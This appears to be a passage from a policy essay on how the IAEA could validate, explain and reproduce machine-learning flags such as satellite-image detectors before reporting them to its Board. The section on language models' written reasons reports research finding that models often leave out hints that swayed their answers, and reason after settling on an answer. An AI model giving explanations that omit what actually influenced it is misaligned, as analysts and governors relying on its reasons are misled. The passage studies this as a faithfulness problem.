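Developers can also train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the complicated one, and then read the surrogate's rules. These rules explain the original model only where the two agree, which an overall rate of agreement doesn't show. If a detector flags 1% of sites, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 99% of the time but explains none of the flags. The Secretariat would therefore need to show how well the surrogate matched the detector on the flagged sites and on similar ones.

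Heat maps and SHAP scores can at least suggest an experiment. If a heat map highlights a ventilation stack, an analyst can edit the stack out of the image and run the model again. If the model's output barely changes, the map was misleading or other features were enough to trigger the flag. Editing can produce an image unlike any in the model's training data, so the analyst should also remove an unimportant feature and compare the results.

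### Confidence figures

A model can output a confidence level with each answer. These levels are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that, for example, about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are correct. A governor could use a calibrated confidence level without knowing how the model works.

Similar average errors can also conceal differences between methods of estimating confidence. Anderson and colleagues compared three such methods for a PNNL language model that sorts scientific abstracts into 60 subjects. The developers tuned the methods to similar calibration errors of about 0.13, meaning that stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by some 13 percentage points on average. But the subjects that one method treated as plausible included the right one about 70% of the time, compared with 83% for another. The method that included the right subject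 most often took more than 80 times as long as the other two.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) list sources of uncertainty in a model's predictions, including noisy data, gaps in the data and inputs outside the range of its training. They also report that different methods of estimating uncertainty gave different results. A report to the Board would therefore have to name the method and the data used to test it. Otherwise, the confidence figure would be as hard to interpret as "very likely" was in the Syrian case.

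### A language model's written reasons

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which would suit a Board report better than a list of SHAP values. Researchers test whether these explanations are accurate by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours one answer. If the model changes its answer to follow the hint but doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a factor that affected its answer.

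Models often fail to acknowledge hints they have been given. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites Anthropic research in which models acknowledged some kinds of hint only 25% of the time. It also reports a keyword count in which 87.5% of the models' working notes acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that users see. Working notes are therefore more informative than final answers, but still incomplete. Other researchers probed models' internal activity and found that some had settled on an answer early and then kept writing out reasoning.

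*Lie to Me* (2026) shows how much measured faithfulness depends on the scoring method. One method judged 69.7% of a set of outputs faithful, while another judged 82.6% of the same set faithful. Explanations from several model families mentioned hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving rule-breaking. Social pressure is the more likely problem in safeguards. If an analyst asks why a building looks like a secret plutonium plant, the model's answer may reflect her suspicion but give other reasons for the conclusion.

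An analyst can check whether the wording of her question influenced a model's answer without trusting the reasons the model gives. If she asks again in neutral terms and the answer changes, her wording influenced the first answer.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

Experiments at Sandia, another US national laboratory, tested how people work with such tools. In one, volunteers searched images for a letter T among similar shapes. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, found that volunteers without an aid were right 79% of the time and that even an aid with 50% accuracy helped. But the more accurate the aid, the fewer of its errors people caught. Volunteers often missed more than half of the targets the aid had failed to mark. A few nuclear specialists who searched photographs for cooling towers did no worse when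 the aid was wrong than when they had no aid, but that group was too small for a firm conclusion.

Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface for a Nuclear Material Measurement Task*, simulated a voice assistant that helps inspectors examine seals. People reported trusting the assistant more when it told them where it had detected tampering. Telling them that its confidence was low was more useful, because they were then more likely to be right when the assistant was wrong. More trust is beneficial only if the tool is reliable, so the Secretariat should judge explanations by how many errors they help staff catch.

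### Relying on tests instead

The IAEA workshop's preference for rigorous validation over full explanation is reasonable, because explanations can fail in these ways and people rely on many instruments they could not explain in detail. But test results apply only to conditions like those of the test.

On test spectra similar to the training data, 98% of the best isotope model's identifications were correct. On 123 spectra from more recent work, the figure was 92%, compared with 68% for commercial software. But the commercial software found 97% of the isotopes present in the newer spectra, while the model found 92%. An analyst who wanted fewer false alarms would choose the model, but might keep the commercial software if missing an isotope was the greater concern.

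Training on simulated data creates a larger gap. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026) reports that a model trained on simulated spectra correctly identified 75% of real ones, and 90% after it was adjusted using unlabelled real spectra. A state could reasonably object to evidence from a model tested only on simulations.

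Developers can also weaken a test by using it too often. Anderson and colleagues point out that developers who keep changing a model and checking it against the same test set gradually fit the model to that set. The Secretariat could prevent this by having another team hold the final test data and use them only once. The IAEA workshop suggested that the agency develop its own benchmarks for satellite images. These could provide the final test data if the developers could not see the answers.

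### What repeating a result requires

A disputed output should at least be repeatable. To run a model again months later and expect the same answer, the Secretariat would need to keep:

- the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, frozen as they were on the day of the flag;
- the original input and a record of every step that prepared it, such as cropping or sharpening an image;
- the versions of the software and the type of processor;
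- the threshold, and the seed that fixes any random choices the software makes.

For a language model, the input includes the full instructions and any documents the software retrieved. An outside company that runs the model may replace the version the agency used, so the agency would need its own copy.

Even with these measures, repeat runs can differ slightly because computers round numbers and different processors may add them in a different order. A score of 0.50001 might become 0.49999, which matters if the threshold is 0.5. A small difference can also change one word in a language model's answer and then everything after it. The Secretariat should therefore record the score as well as the flag, and state in advance how close a repeat result must be to the original.

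On the day of the flag, the agency could calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's files and deposit it with an outside body. If a dispute followed, the agency could show that it had not altered the model since that day, because changing even a single weight would change the fingerprint. Nobody could reconstruct the model from the fingerprint.

Retraining the model is a harder test. As Wu and colleagues explain, training usually starts from random weights and can produce a different model each time. In the isotope study, the share of isotopes that the best model found varied by less than one percentage point between training runs, but individual results can change even when the average is stable. If the Secretariat trained ten versions on the same data and only four flagged the building, the original flag would have depended heavily on chance. Even if all ten flagged it, an error in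 the training data could still be the cause.

### From a flag to a Board report

An invented case shows when these checks would matter. Suppose that the Secretariat runs a detector over satellite images of 10,000 industrial sites in many countries, looking for undeclared uranium plants. Two of the sites are real uranium plants. The detector flags 95% of real plants and, by mistake, 1% of innocent sites. On average it will flag 1.9 real plants and about 100 innocent sites, so the chance that a flagged site is real is:

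1.9/(1.9 + 99.98) ≈ 2%

If the developers had tested the detector on equal numbers of real and innocent sites, 99% of its flags would have been right. A confidence figure calibrated on that test would be badly wrong here, because real plants are much rarer among the 10,000 sites. Lalor and colleagues call this kind of change in proportions "prior shift".

One of the flagged sites is a walled building that the state describes as a battery recycling works. Staff then find that its owner has bought acid-resistant tanks and special air filters. Suppose that half of the real plants and 1% of the innocent sites would have made such purchases, which makes the purchases 50 times more likely at a real plant. Among the flagged sites, an average of 0.95 real plants and 1.0 innocent sites would then have made them. The probability that this site is a real plant rises to about 49%, just short of the balance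 of probabilities that Carlson would require for a finding.

The 49% figure holds only if the purchases are independent of whatever triggered the flag. If the detector tends to flag chemical works by mistake, perhaps 10% of the innocent sites it flags have bought such tanks and filters, and the probability would be only about 9%. The probability also depends on the number of real plants, which nobody would know. If there were 20 instead of two, and the purchases were still 50 times more likely at a real plant than at an innocent site, the probability would be about 90%. The Secretariat could avoid some of this uncertainty by giving governors the error rates and the strength of the other evidence instead of a single probability.

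A probability of 2% is enough to justify looking at a site more closely, and 49% is enough to ask the state for an explanation and a visit. The state would want to know why the Secretariat was asking:

| What the state could demand | What the Secretariat could provide | What it might withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The building, the dates and the suspected activity | All of these | Nothing |
| The images | Commercial images | Images that another government supplied in confidence |
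| The detector's error rates | False alarms overall and for chemical works | The kinds of plant it tends to miss |
| Proof that the result can be repeated | The fingerprint and a report from an outside laboratory that reran the model | The weights, the threshold and training images from other states' plants |
| The purchase records | The goods and the dates | The source |

There are good reasons to withhold most of the items in the last column. A state that had the model's weights could test disguises until one worked, and details of other states' plants are confidential. The specialists Murphy and Barr consulted listed how much to share, and with whom, as an open problem. Even without the weights, though, the state could show that it recycles batteries if it knew which building and purchases were at issue. It could then produce invoices and invite inspectors to see the tanks.

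Suppose that the state agrees to a visit and the inspectors' samples contain processed uranium that it has not declared. If such particles are 10,000 times likelier at a real plant, the probabilities are:

| Evidence so far | Counting the flag | Leaving the flag out |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the search | 2% | 0.02% |
| Purchases | 49% | 1% |
| Purchases and samples | More than 99.9% | 99% |

Once the samples are in, the Secretariat could leave the detector out of its argument. Any dispute would then be about the particles, which other laboratories can measure again. But the samples might be weaker evidence than this. If contamination put such particles in one in every 1,000 samples from innocent sites, a sample from a real plant could be at most 1,000 times more likely to contain them. Without the detector's flag, the probability that the site is a real plant would then be about 91%.

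The Secretariat could not drop the flag before the visit, because without it the purchases give a probability of only 1%. If the state refused access, the Secretariat would have to defend a request that relied heavily on an output nobody could fully explain. It could show governors the images, the error rates and the outside laboratory's report. If the Board then demanded access and the state still refused, governors could act on the refusal, as they did with North Korea.

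Even if the IAEA leaves the flag out of a report, it should tell governors that software searched 10,000 sites to find this one. A governor who did not know this might start by assuming a 50% chance that the building was a secret plant, and the purchases alone would then seem to raise the probability to 98%.
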